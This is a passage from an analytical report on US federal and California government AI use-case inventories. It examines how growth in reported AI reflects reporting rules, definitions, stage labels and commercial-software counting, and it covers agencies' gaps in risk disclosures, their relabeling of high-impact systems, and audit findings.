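|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (15,000 or more) | 13 | 13 | 114 | 211 |
| Midsize (1,000 to 14,999) | 8 | 17 | 32 | 48 |
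| Small (under 1,000) | 0 | 11 | 4 | 5 |

The number of reporting agencies nearly doubled in two years, and all of the new ones were midsize or small. The rules now also cover independent regulators such as the Federal Reserve, so an agency's first report does not necessarily mean it has just started using AI. Brookings takes the increase as a sign of growing awareness of AI's potential, which may be part of the explanation.

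However, first-time reporters account for little of the increase in use cases between 2024 and 2025. The 13 large agencies added an average of 97 use cases each, or about 1,260 in total, which is about 85 percent of the inventory's growth of 1,478. Since 13 large agencies were already reporting in 2023, none of that 85 percent should come from first-time reporters.

The other 15 percent, a net increase of about 215 use cases, came from midsize and small agencies, including the nine first-time reporters. Brookings does not give the number of use cases for the nine, but the averages give a rough range. Nine typical small agencies would have added about 45 use cases, or 3 percent of total growth. Nine typical midsize agencies would have added about 430, or 29 percent, but that would mean the other midsize and small agencies lost more than 200 in total. The low end seems more plausible, since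 a first inventory is likely to be short. The Small Business Administration (SBA), which published its first inventory in this round, listed seven.

Most of the growth came from agencies that had reported before, so it can't be explained merely by more agencies reporting. It is still unclear whether the repeat reporters were using more AI or describing more of their use. NASA, one of the repeat reporters, says its increase came from describing more of its use.

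The inventory's total depends heavily on a few agencies. The Department of Health and Human Services, NASA, Veterans Affairs, Energy and Justice together listed 1,893 use cases for 2025, or 52 percent of the inventory. The 11 small agencies listed 60. If every missing small agency filed a list of average length, the total would hardly change, but the share of agencies reporting AI could change a great deal. An omission by a large department affects the total more than a dozen commissions failing to file.

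### Why generative AI appeared to spread to almost every agency

In July 2025, GAO reported that use cases for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, rose nearly ninefold at 11 federal agencies, from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. Seven of the 11 agencies reported such uses in 2023, and ten did in 2024.

GAO selected 12 agencies that had publicly reported generative AI in 2023 or 2024, then left the Defense Department out of the count because it files no inventory. Four of the remaining 11 (the Interior Department, the General Services Administration, the National Science Foundation and OPM) had reported none in 2023 and qualified only because they reported some in 2024, so an increase was certain for these four. That makes GAO's finding that generative AI use expanded at ten of the 11 agencies much less surprising. The finding also does not show that 91 percent of federal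 agencies were using generative AI, because agencies that reported none in both years could not be selected.

The selection distorts the totals less. Leaving out an agency with no generative AI in either year doesn't change them. The 282 is an actual count for these agencies and a minimum for all agencies' reported uses that year. But the nine-fold rise may not hold for the whole government, since GAO does not claim to have included every agency that reported generative AI. The 11 agencies were also not typical in their reporting of AI overall. Their use cases of all kinds rose by 94 percent, from 571 to 1,110, while the consolidated inventory grew by at least 147 percent over the same period, even using the first 2024 release.

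Many of the 282 were also still plans. For 84, the agency had only described a need and its main requirements, and another 75 were in acquisition or development. GAO judged the data reliable enough for "a general overview", which is about right. Generative AI spread quickly through the plans and operations of the agencies that reported it, but the figures can't show how many other agencies were using it without listing it.

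### Is the inventory close to a census?

A census is meant to count every member of a population, so it has no sampling error and, if everyone is counted, no self-selection. In *From the firm- to the application-level*, Castellacci (2026) argues that the legal duty to report brings the US inventory "close to a census".

The US inventory is far more comprehensive than the two datasets Castellacci compares it with, which are 33 corporate examples that the World Economic Forum picked for their success and a British register of 141 records. It also has advantages that a voluntary survey lacks. All the large agencies that Brookings counted in 2023 appear to have kept reporting, and OMB tells agencies to include a use case if they are unsure and requires a notice from those with no AI.

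Agencies do not always report their AI use, even when they are required to. The requirement had been in force for almost two years when the Stanford team found that about half of the large agencies with known AI had published no inventory. In December 2024, two years after Congress put the requirement into law, OMB's first release of that year's inventory was missing 18 percent of the entries in the eventual full version.

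The SBA went even longer without an inventory, publishing none for 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. Lawrence and colleagues list it among the agencies that posted an inventory or an explanation after their study came out, so it presumably posted only an explanation. The agency published its first inventory in March 2026, two months late, and officials told GAO that the seven use cases in it were not close to full implementation.

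That inventory was also incomplete. The SBA's inspector general found that it omitted a pilot program for detecting fraud in pandemic loans, FedScoop reported. The SBA had signed a $300,000 contract with the data company Palantir in January 2026 for the program, called a "Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp" in contracting documents. Managers told the inspector general that the pilot did not qualify as high-impact, although the model could flag loans as fraudulent. But agencies also have to list use cases that are not high-impact, so this would not justify the omission. The timing might be a better justification, because the contract came after the December deadline for submissions to OMB. But the SBA did not publish its list until March, and OMB encourages agencies to keep their public lists current.

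One small agency's bad record can't settle the question for the whole government, but NASA is a harder case for the census view. If NASA's use of AI barely changed, most of its roughly 400 extra entries for 2025 describe work that already existed in 2024 but was missing from that year's file. The research exemption may have covered that work in 2024, in which case the inventory may have been fairly complete under the reporting rules but still left out much of NASA's AI. GAO had also told 15 agencies in 2023 to bring their inventories into line with the guidance, so the omissions and errors were not confined to agencies that filed late.

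Brookings notes that the inventory's use cases do not account for AI that DOGE, the cost-cutting initiative, deployed in agencies. Systems can also disappear from one year's inventory to the next without explanation. FedScoop found that the FBI's use of Amazon's image recognition service, Rekognition, was in the 2023 inventory but not in the Justice Department's 2024 one. The FBI may have stopped using Rekognition, but then a reader would expect to find it in the 2024 inventory's category for retired uses.

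Castellacci's argument therefore holds only for the individual use cases in OMB's public file. The 3,611 entries include all of these, which is enough for his main purpose of finding real examples of different kinds of AI. But they cannot be assumed to cover nearly all federal AI, or even nearly all the civilian AI that agencies had to report, because nobody has measured how much is missing. His percentages are further limited because only 1,140 entries contained enough information for him to classify. It is safer to treat the inventory as a minimum count of the reporting agencies' AI uses.

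### The 2026 round

OMB appears not to have published instructions for the 2026 inventory by early December 2026. Agencies received them sooner in earlier rounds. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) is dated August 14, and FedScoop reported that internal guidance with deadlines was circulating by June 2025. OMB may well have sent this year's instructions privately again. Agencies must file each year whether or not OMB issues instructions.

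Several agencies changed their 2025 lists around the April 2026 deadline for safeguards on high-impact AI, adding detail or removing the high-impact label. OMB last updated its consolidated government-wide file on April 14, so an agency's website may now differ from its entries in that file. Anyone who calculates growth for 2026 will need to note the date of both files, or late filings could again be mistaken for new AI.

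## How definitions change the count

Even if every agency filed on time, the number of reported AI use cases could rise or fall without any change in the AI that agencies run. The total depends on what qualifies as AI, where one use case ends and the next begins, whether the list includes planned and retired systems, and how ordinary commercial software is counted.

A hypothetical water department has seven bureaus. It runs three machine-learning systems, built by contractors, that forecast floods, find leaks and pick wells for inspection. It also uses three simple regression models (formulas fitted to past data) to predict things like next month's demand. It is piloting two more systems and planning another three, and it retired one in the spring. All seven bureaus use the same commercial assistant for four tasks: drafting letters, summarizing reports, writing code and transcribing meetings.

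| What the department has to list | Entries |
|---|---|
| Custom-built systems in operation, without the regression models | 3 |
| The above plus the regression models | 6 |
| The above plus pilots, plans and the retired system | 12 |
| The above plus the assistant, listed once | 13 |
| The above, with the assistant listed once per bureau | 19 |
| The above, with the assistant listed for each task in each bureau | 40 |

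The department could truthfully report 3, 12 or 40 use cases. Under the 2025 federal rules it would probably list 12 and report the assistant on a separate form. If it followed the first rule one year and the last rule the next, its AI use would seem to have grown about thirteenfold.

### What counts as AI

Federal agencies use a definition that Congress wrote into the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. It covers any system that fits at least one of five descriptions:

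- It performs tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, or it learns from experience and improves when it receives data.
- It solves tasks that require human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication or physical action.
- Its designers meant it to think or act like a human. Neural networks are one example.
- It is a set of techniques, such as machine learning, for approximating a cognitive task.
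- Its designers meant it to act rationally, like a robot or software agent that perceives, plans and acts to achieve goals.

Read literally, this definition could include a lot of ordinary software. OMB narrowed it in its 2024 instructions by excluding systems that only follow rules people wrote, but told agencies that no system is too simple to qualify, regardless of its model type or number of parameters. A formula with two variables can therefore count as AI if a computer fitted it to data, while a benefits program that applies 500 handwritten rules to millions of claims does not.

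Regression models are the hardest case. According to GAO, government-wide guidance required agencies to include all of them in 2023, regardless of complexity, but not in 2024. In 2024 an agency could reasonably have dropped its regressions because the explicit requirement was gone, or kept them because OMB had ruled out simplicity as a reason to leave a system out. IRS officials told GAO that changes in guidance may have added or removed some of their entries, and they called the definition of AI a moving target. OMB's instructions for 2024 and 2025 both use the 2019 definition, so the guidance around the definition changed between those rounds, but the definition did not.

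Changing rules can also make existing AI uses look new. GAO found 43 IRS use cases that began before August 2022, when the agency published its first list, but did not enter its internal inventory until 2023 or later. Officials blamed some of the delays on changing requirements about which technologies to include. A project to identify possible insider threats among users of IRS systems began in November 2022 and first appeared in June 2025.

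Start dates give a better idea of how fast the IRS's AI grew. The agency listed 10 use cases in 2022 and had 126 active ones in June 2025, which looks like a twelvefold increase. But 42 of those 126 had begun before June 2022, so the real increase was threefold at most. (It was smaller if the IRS has since retired other use cases that were active in 2022.)

The Energy Department's list changed even more abruptly. FedScoop reported that the department's 2023 inventory was roughly four times as long as the previous one and appeared to repeat few if any of its use cases. The department said "enhanced" guidance from the White House had made the list more comprehensive. It probably had not replaced nearly all of its AI within a year.

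### Where one use case ends and the next begins

OMB defines a use case as the "specific scenario" in which an agency develops, buys or uses AI to advance its mission, improve decisions or benefit the public. The definition doesn't include a test for whether two scenarios are the same. At the IRS, one use case may contain several models and draw on several datasets. The IRS has also split entries after deciding that they covered more than one use case, which lengthens the list without adding any AI.

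A large department may list the same product more than once when several of its bureaus use it. Das and colleagues point out that the Justice Department's inventory has two entries called "Thomson Reuters CLEAR". One belongs to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives and the other to the US National Central Bureau, which works with Interpol. A department that listed its software centrally might have filed one entry. PATTERN, a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, also appears twice in the 2025 file, once under the Bureau of Prisons and once under the Office of Justice Programs.

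Veterans Affairs sometimes divides its list by equipment model. It has one entry for the Vivid iq, an ultrasound machine, and another for the Vivid E80, E90 and E95, though it reported the same output for both entries in 2025. It could just as well have filed one entry for all four models or a separate entry for each.

An agency can have good reason to list a product several times. Firearms investigators and Interpol liaison officers may search the same database for different reasons and under different safeguards, and a single entry would hide that. Castellacci argues for treating each application, a combination of technology, function and purpose, as the unit of analysis, because one organization can have many applications with different origins and purposes. This unit works well for describing AI use but is less useful for counting it, because the total depends on how finely each agency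 divides its functions. A department with 200 entries may have more AI than one with 100, or its bureaus may just have reported separately.

### Which stages count

The 2025 inventory covered four stages: pre-deployment (development or acquisition), pilot, deployed and retired. Most headlines report the sum of all four.

The count depends heavily on which stages are included. In GAO's breakdown of inventories for fiscal year 2022, agencies described 516 use cases as planned and 228 as in production. Another 346 had an unknown stage, and 151 had some other description, such as "exploratory". The total was 1,241, but the number in use could have been from 228 to 725, depending on how many of the unclear entries were already running. Planned use cases made up 42 percent of all entries and 69 percent of those with a clear stage.

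Agencies don't always use the official stages. In 2024, NASA listed a navigation system for its Perseverance Mars rover as "In production", which was not one of that year's five options.

Das and colleagues show what happened to individual use cases by comparing the 1,332 that they could match between the 2024 and 2025 files:

| Stage | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | 543 | 313 |
| Pilot | 171 | 119 |
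| Deployed | 584 | 579 |
| Retired | 26 | 258 |
| Unknown or other | 8 | 63 |
| Total | 1,332 | 1,332 |

These figures cover only use cases that appear in both files, so the total is the same in both years, and the figures can't show whether deployment grew across the government. The number deployed hardly changed, but the number not marked as retired fell by 18 percent, from 1,306 to 1,074. At least 258 of the 3,611 entries for 2025, or 7 percent, describe AI that agencies had already retired.

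Plans also seem to be a poor guide to future use. Of the 543 use cases in pre-deployment in 2024, agencies had deployed 75 and retired 128 a year later, and half were still in pre-deployment.

In 2024, OMB told agencies to keep retired use cases on their lists and mark them as no longer in use. Under that rule, an agency's list would have grown every year even if it retired one system for every new one it started. The 2025 instructions let agencies drop a retired use case after one more inventory.

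The 2024 instructions excluded research and development, which they defined to include devising new applications of existing knowledge. The 2025 instructions still exempt some research, but not research aimed at a particular agency application. For example, a NASA team working on a tool to schedule telescope time could normally have left it out in 2024 but would have had to list it in 2025. This change fits NASA's account of why its 2025 list was so much longer.

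### Whether to list commercial software

Early federal guidance told agencies to leave out "AI embedded within common commercial products". It gave word processors and map navigation as examples but did not define the exemption further, according to a federal advisory committee's recommendation, *Expand the AI Use Case Inventory by Limiting the Common Commercial Products* (2024). An agency could therefore argue that almost any widely sold product was exempt.

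OMB now requires agencies to report commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) AI, meaning AI in standard commercial products, but not to list each use separately. OMB reasoned that AI has spread so widely through commercial software that separate entries would be "impracticable", but it also concluded that the law does not allow agencies to omit these uses. Agencies must therefore certify each year which of 20 common tasks they use such AI for, and they may report a task once even if many offices do it. The tasks include writing code, managing cybersecurity and unlocking phones by face recognition. They also include word processing and planning travel routes, the two examples of uses that agencies could once leave out. Agencies must still list any high-impact use individually.

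OMB's practical concern is reasonable. The assistant alone would account for 28 of the water department's 40 entries, and a reader looking for the flood model would have to search through them. But changing the form also changed the results. In 2024, agencies marked in each entry whether the use case was one of 19 listed commercial AI tasks. In 2025, OMB asked each agency once about each task. Das and colleagues found that the share of agencies that reported using commercial AI to summarize long reports rose from 39.0 percent to 86.7 percent.

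They attribute some of that rise to growing use of AI and some to the new format. In 2024, an agency counted only if someone had filed an entry for the use and marked the right task. In 2025, a single yes was enough to count the whole agency, even if only one office used the tool.

The 2025 figure also depends on which agencies are in the denominator. The 86.7 percent is 39 of the 45 agencies in the commercial file. If none of the other 11 agencies that submitted something for 2025 used AI for this task, the share would be 70 percent. The 2025 form probably better reflects how common such tools are, but the difference between the two years does not measure growth.

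The new file shows how much agencies rely on one supplier, since 37 of the 45 named Microsoft Copilot, but it contains little about what they do with it. OSHRC's *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025) is a form from the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, a small agency that hears disputes over workplace safety citations. The commission answered yes or no for each task, and for each yes it named a product and gave a range for the number of licenses or users. It reported editing images with "Microsoft 365 apps" and gave a range of 1 to 100, which could mean one person or most of the staff. Das and colleagues note that OMB asked nothing on this form about data or oversight, so there is no account of individual uses of the most widespread federal AI.

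### Why California reported none and then six

California's inventory is much narrower. A 2023 state law requires an annual list of "high-risk automated decision systems", which assist or replace human discretion in decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. These include decisions about housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice. Software counts as an automated decision system only if it produces a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, and materially affects people.

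In the first round, 198 of 204 state agencies responded, and none reported a high-risk system, according to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025). The definition may have been too narrow to capture any system, but this result alone does not establish that.

In the second round, however, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), published in June, lists six systems in use under the same legal definition. The prison system has three, including COMPAS, which helps decide what rehabilitation a prisoner needs, and another that predicts whether a parolee will be arrested for a felony within three years. California State University has two, one for remote exams and one that detects AI-written assignments. The sixth screens unemployment claims for fraud. The inventory also includes a system in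 development and a discontinued trial.

Some of these systems were not new. Prison officials had used COMPAS for at least a decade, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026), so it was in use when the state reported none. The count was wrong despite a 97 percent response rate, because the missing systems belonged to agencies that had answered.

The state's technology department attributed the new result to closer scrutiny, including meetings with agencies, KPBS reported. Those meetings also led six agencies to withdraw seven systems, among them a cybersecurity tool, two traffic research systems and a program for analyzing bills. In most cases, the agency decided the system did not materially affect any individual. One agency had already turned off the AI features in its product.

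The count of six may still be too low. The department describes interviews with agencies that had reported a high-risk system, which are a good way to remove wrong entries. But agencies that wrongly answered "none" apparently faced no similar questioning, though they could file a late addition.

Even a perfect count of high-risk systems would not measure how much AI California uses. KPBS notes that the inventory leaves out Poppy, an AI assistant for state employees that 67 departments helped test, and the state university's contract for a version of ChatGPT. Neither is necessarily high-risk, but together they may reach far more people than some of the six systems on the list.

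Comparing California's six with the federal government's 3,611 would therefore be meaningless. The same problem affects international comparisons. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries and found that differences in scope, forms and reporting practices change how government AI use appears. Where several sources covered the same jurisdiction, their records overlapped only in part. A government can appear to use much more AI in one register than in another.

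### A new name for the same technology

President Trump's order to call AI "super intelligence" did not change the legal definition, but wording can still greatly change answers. Castellacci cites a study in which 7 percent of US firms said they used AI to produce goods or services, while 17 percent said they used it in any business function.

The federal change renames what the question asks about but keeps the same scope, so its effect may be much smaller. But many people understand "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than any human. An official who sees the new term on a form and doesn't look up the 2019 definition may well leave out a leak detector or a transcription tool.

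## Unanswered questions inside inventory entries

Each entry adds one to the inventory's total, however little the agency wrote in it. In 2024, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) reported that its Care Assessment Needs Score uses patients' medical conditions, laboratory results, medications and social history, and that its demographic variables include race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status. In 2025, the VA left the questions about data and demographic variables blank, but the use case still counted as one entry.

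Blanks like these are item nonresponse. Das and colleagues measured them in November 2026 by following individual use cases through the 2023, 2024 and 2025 files. They recorded whether agencies answered, not whether the answers were true. (In 2024 VA also stated that the Care Assessment Needs Score involved no personally identifiable information, which is hard to square with a model that runs on patients' medical records.)

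### How the study linked entries

Das and colleagues relied mostly on names because the 2024 file has no identification numbers and OMB let agencies remove them from their public lists for 2025.

Within each agency, they accepted pairs of entries with the same title, ignoring capitalization and the term "AI". When several entries shared a title, they also compared bureaus. They also accepted a pair if one title began with the other and the shorter one had at least 40 characters. This rule matched a National Archives search tool whose 2025 title was the old one with a nickname added. They kept a match only if neither entry could be paired with any other. These rules produced 1,162 of the 1,332 pairs for 2024 and 2025.

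For the entries left over, software gave every possible pair a similarity score:

score = 0.72 × title similarity + 0.20 × description similarity + 0.08 × bureau similarity

Each similarity runs from 0 to 1. An algorithm then chose the set of one-to-one pairs with the highest total score in each agency. Das reviewed the pairs that scored at least 0.48 and had either fairly similar titles or somewhat less similar titles with similar descriptions. Das accepted 170 of these 186 candidates and rejected the other 16.

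The score depends mostly on titles. For example, the descriptions of the two "Taxpayer 90" entries at the IRS had a similarity of zero, so the entries were matched on their names and bureaus. Nobody has a list of the true matches, so the error rate is unknown, though the human review should have removed most false matches.

### Why the study ignored some blanks

VA's 2025 entry for the GE Logiq E10, an ultrasound machine, shows why an analyst can't just count empty cells. VA omitted a required answer when it did not say whether the use involves personal information, because OMB required that answer for any pilot or deployed use. But VA did not have to say whether it had completed an impact assessment, because OMB required that answer only for deployed high-impact uses and VA had labeled the machine "not high-impact".

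Das and colleagues worked out from OMB's instructions which answers each entry required, and compared 2024 with 2025 only where OMB required an answer in both years. Otherwise, a change in the questionnaire would look like a change in openness. (The 2023 file came without the necessary instructions, so they left it out of this comparison.)

The restriction shrinks the sample. Of the 1,332 matched use cases, 548 required an answer in both years about how the agency had obtained the system, but only 26 required one about an impact assessment. Agencies answered the impact assessment question in both years for 17 of the 26 and dropped their answer for the other nine. Twenty-six cases are too few to say much about trends in safeguards, and the wording of the answers had also changed.

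### Two departments account for most of the change

The comparison is more informative for basic facts about each system:

| Question | Use cases compared | Answers gained in 2025 | Gained at Justice | Answers lost in 2025 | Lost at VA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What data the AI uses | 548 | 140 | 105 | 46 | 34 |
| Whether it involves personal information | 485 | 102 | 100 | 90 | 76 |
| Whether it has a security authorization | 548 | 110 | 105 | 89 | 84 |

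Across four questions, the Justice Department supplied 89 percent of the new answers, and VA accounted for 84 percent of the answers that disappeared. The fourth question is apparently about how the agency obtained the system.

Justice left the question about personal information blank in every 2024 entry that required an answer, and it left none blank in 2025. VA answered it for nearly all of its entries in 2024 and left it blank for all 159 in 2025. This looks more like a department-wide decision or form problem than forgetfulness or uncertainty about particular systems, which would have left a more scattered pattern of blanks.

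This is hard to see in the totals. The share of matched use cases with an answer about personal information rose only slightly, from about 78 to 81 percent, even though 192 of the 485 answers had appeared or disappeared. Agencies in general did not become more forthcoming, since only two of the 102 new answers came from outside the Justice Department.

Agencies can also leave fewer blanks without giving more information. Among all entries that required an answer about demographic variables, the share left blank fell from 57.6 to 34.5 percent, but the number that named any such variable also fell, from 65 to 36. Many agencies gave only a general assurance that they complied with the law.

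An agency can also fill in a field every year but reverse its answer. In 2024 the Interior Department reported a security authorization for about three-quarters of its matched use cases, and in 2025 it reported none for 88 percent of them. Das and colleagues could not tell whether the department had changed its procedures or only its interpretation of the question.

### How the impact label removes questions

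The nine risk questions apply only to deployed high-impact use cases. If an agency removes the high-impact label from a use case, it no longer has to answer them, and any it had wrongly left blank no longer count as omissions.

The Justice Department uses LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial product, and described its outputs identically in its 2024 and 2025 inventories. In 2024 it labeled the use "rights-impacting" but did not say whether it had done an impact assessment. In 2025 it moved the use to a new category, "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", where the question about impact assessments does not apply.

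That category holds 110 entries. It is for AI that would normally be high-impact but that the agency has determined is not, and the agency must explain why in writing. Agencies did so for 109 of the 110, but Das and colleagues found only 69 different explanations. The Justice Department used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries. For several entries, the Energy Department wrote only that the system was still in development and that nobody had determined its impact yet.

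The usual explanation is that the AI is not a "principal basis" for any decision. FedScoop reported that DHS gave this reason for ELITE, a Palantir tool, and added that the tool outputs only address data. Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that this test is "extremely narrow". Friedler, who worked on the Biden memorandum, argued that it is also hard to apply, because AI often informs a person who then makes the decision. She thinks it would be easier to ask whether the AI plays any part in the decision-making process.

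Agencies seem to read the high-impact test differently. According to Brookings, ICE removed use cases from the high-impact category if their output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, kept the label on use cases while noting that the output was not the sole basis. At Justice, the Bureau of Prisons labeled its entry for PATTERN, the reoffending score, "not high-impact", while the Office of Justice Programs labeled its own "high-impact". VA labeled only one of its two matching entries for Vivid ultrasound machines "high-impact".

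How an agency labels an AI use can affect which safeguards apply to it. VA is testing Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to medical appointments and drafts notes for the patient's record. VA labeled this use high-impact, which triggered testing, monitoring and training. Its staff also use two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, for similar work, but VA did not label those high-impact. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) concluded that this decision had prevented the same safeguards from being applied to the chat tools. Of 135 prompts staff had shared with each other, 79 were clinical, and 56 of those were for writing clinical notes.

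VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to a search engine and pointed out that they were supposed to minimize bureaucratic oversight, as OMB's memorandum asks. The inspector general rejected the comparison because the tools write new text that can end up in a patient's record. VA has agreed to evaluate whether the scribe's safeguards should also apply to the chat tools, with a target date of April 2027.

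### How many use cases lost the label

Brookings and Das et al. both looked for use cases that had one of the two top labels in 2024 ("rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting") but were no longer in the top category in 2025.

| | Das and colleagues | Brookings |
|---|---|---|
| Matched use cases with a top label in 2024 | 272 | 207 |
| High-impact in 2025 | 228 | 175 |
| No longer in the top category | 44 | 32 |
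| Share that left | 16% | 15% |

The counts differ mainly because Brookings matched entries by agency and name, so it missed renamed ones. Das and colleagues recovered some of these through partial titles and human review. The shares are almost the same, which suggests renamed use cases were not much more likely than others to lose the label.

Neither study could follow every use case. Brookings counted 351 with a top label in 2024, and even the larger match leaves 79 of them unaccounted for. The share that left the top category is therefore between about 13 percent, if all 79 kept the label under unrecognizable names, and 35 percent, if none did. In the latter case, some of the 79 may have dropped out of the inventory altogether.

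Some use cases were upgraded instead. Das and colleagues found 13 that had neither label in 2024 and became high-impact in 2025, plus eight that became high-impact after a blank or unclear label in 2024. Brookings, which matched fewer use cases, found eight upgrades.

Some agencies may have dropped the label because a later review found their 2024 labeling too cautious, which would not be evasion. But agencies often don't explain the change. Of the 44 use cases, 16 moved to the "presumed" category, which requires a justification. The other 28 moved to "not high-impact", which doesn't require one, and agencies gave no reason for 18 of them.

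OMB's rule change may explain less about the downgrades Brookings found than it seems to. Brookings describes the 2024 test as broader, covering AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. But Das and colleagues note that the 2024 definitions already referred to a principal basis, and more than half of the downgrades relied on that phrase. Agencies may therefore have changed their interpretation more than OMB changed the test.

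### How much risk information is missing

Agencies had to describe the potential impacts of each deployed high-impact use case and how they had identified those impacts. Das and colleagues found this answer blank in 102 entries, or 44.9 percent, which implies a total of 227 deployed high-impact entries. VA accounted for 94 of the 102 blanks. Its later update suggests that it had exactly 94 such entries, so it appears to have left the question blank every time. The other agencies left it blank in only eight of 133 entries, or 6 percent.

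Brookings reported a much higher figure: more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact use cases lacked some required information about risk. The two findings are compatible because Das and colleagues counted blanks in a single question, while Brookings counted a use case if any required information was missing. Brookings also treated a safeguard that was "in process" as missing, because the AI was already in use. Justice, for example, reported that operator training was in progress for all its entries. Since the 85 percent includes unfinished safeguards as well as unanswered questions, it is not a rate of item nonresponse.

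Counting only blank fields makes inventory entries look more informative than they are. For one résumé-screening tool, DHS wrote that the impact assessment would identify the potential impacts. That response counts as an answer, even though it names no impacts.

### What an empty or negative answer means

Das and colleagues sorted answers into six types: a substantive answer, "no", "not applicable", unknown, withheld and blank. Four of these are easy to confuse:

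- A "no" is an answer. If an agency reports that it has no appeal process, the use case belongs in the denominator and counts against the share that have one.
- "Not applicable" is the agency's opinion that the question does not fit. An analyst who accepts it should take the use case out of the denominator, but the agency may be wrong.
- A withheld answer may exist in OMB's copy of the inventory, so it is unknown to the public but not necessarily to the government.
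- A blank could stand for anything if the agency had to answer. If it did not have to, the use case should not be in the calculation at all.

The way an analyst treats unanswered questions can change a percentage several-fold. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent reconstruction of OMB's file, covers 445 high-impact use cases. Agencies reported an established appeal process for 16 of them, one in progress for 78, and "not applicable" for 34, and gave no answer for the other 317.

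| Use cases in the denominator | Share with an established appeal process |
|---|---|
| All 445 high-impact use cases | 4% |
| The 227 that were deployed | 7% |
| The 128 with any answer | 13% |
| The 94 with an answer other than "not applicable" | 17% |

The second row is based on the assumption that all 16 were deployed. It most closely matches what agencies had to report, but it counts each blank as having no appeal process. If every deployed use case with a blank had an appeal process, the share would be about 51 percent. VA's blanks account for nearly all of that uncertainty.

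The table in AI Analytics counts use cases, so it does not support the conclusion that roughly seven in ten "agencies" have said nothing about each safeguard. VA alone accounts for 94 of the use cases left unanswered. The figure also includes about 218 high-impact use cases that were not deployed and therefore required no answer, so only about 100 of the 317 blanks on appeals were omissions. The total of 445 high-impact use cases is also easy to get wrong because, as AI Analytics warns, a search of the file for "high-impact" also picks up the 110 entries that agencies presumed to be high-impact but decided were not.

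The same problem affects simple facts. According to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*, DHS reported using personal information in 23 percent of its 2024 use cases and gave no label for another 63 percent. The share is about 62 percent among labeled use cases, but it could be anywhere from 23 to 86 percent of the whole list, depending on the unlabeled ones. Most of the unlabeled use cases were new or retired projects, so they may not resemble the labeled ones.

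### The agencies' side

Timing explains some of the gaps. Agencies' lists were due in January 2026, more than two months before the April 3 deadline for safeguards, and OMB told agencies to update them accordingly. "In progress" could therefore be a proper answer in January. A blank was harder to justify, because OMB required an answer for deployed high-impact uses even before the April deadline. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, also pointed out that agencies had been working on similar safeguards since March 2024.

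Legal withholding can't explain many of the visible gaps. OMB told agencies to remove only the protected details and publish the rest of the entry, as the Labor Department did when it withheld particular fields. AI Analytics found only 24 entries marked as withheld, including 15 from NASA and none from VA.

VA filled in its blanks around the April deadline, answering all nine risk questions for 90 deployed high-impact use cases and moving four others back to pre-deployment or retiring them, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. If nothing else changed, the share of deployed high-impact use cases with a blank about potential impacts would have fallen from 44.9 percent to under 4 percent. Das and colleagues used OMB's consolidated file, which did not include these answers, so their figure is accurate for that file but does not describe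 the current state of VA's inventory. Friedler had also said that VA might still be applying its safeguards and have merely stopped publishing the details.

Other agencies met the deadline partly by changing uses from high-impact to not high-impact, so the risk questions no longer apply to those uses. The Energy Department did this for two deployed uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records management system. These may well be sensible corrections, since an office assistant is an odd fit for the high-impact category.

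DHS posted its update in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that DHS had generally completed its risk answers by then, but had also removed some. Customs and Border Protection took a mobile identity tool for travelers out of the high-impact category without giving a reason, and erased risk answers it had already published. The Transportation Security Administration moved a screening tool called "Answer Engine" into the high-impact category and described its safeguards, but marked an appeal process "not applicable". Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, objected that the tool could lead to someone being detained or prevented from traveling.

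A use case's listed stage of development, like its label, can exempt it from the risk questions. In January, ICE listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as "pre-deployment," so the agency did not have to answer those questions. The July update gives June 2025 as the date the tool went into use.

ICE also moved a license plate reader from "deployed" back to "pilot", although the tool had been operating since September 2025. ICE deleted the tool's risk answers, which had all read "in progress". OMB exempts pilots from the minimum safeguards if they are limited in scale and duration, so the tool no longer counts as a deployed high-impact use case with unfinished safeguards. This raises DHS's completion rate, even though ICE has not reported finishing any of the tool's safeguards.

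## What auditors found when they checked agencies' own records

ICE now calls its license plate reader a pilot in the public DHS inventory. Checking whether that label is right requires contracts, user numbers and interviews with the people who run the tool. Outsiders rarely get these, but auditors can ask for them.

Auditors can also compare different versions of the same list. An agency may keep an inventory for its own managers, send OMB a copy, and publish a shorter version. A reader who has only the public version can't tell whether the agency lawfully withheld a system, hasn't listed it yet, or doesn't know about it.

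Auditors with access to internal records can also find out what a system does. At the IRS, for example, officials usually review an AI system's fraud warnings before acting on them, but GAO found two exceptions. One system pauses a tax refund if the return may involve identity theft, and an employee reviews the case only afterward. The other decides whether to give relief to taxpayers whose accounts the IRS had earlier flagged as at risk of identity theft.

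Audits are slow, however. The IRS audit ran from April 2024 to March 2026, and by the time it came out, the agency had retired several of the use cases it covered. Auditors also depend on agencies to cooperate, and several agencies did not when GAO asked about DOGE's handling of data.

### The 2023 review of 23 agencies

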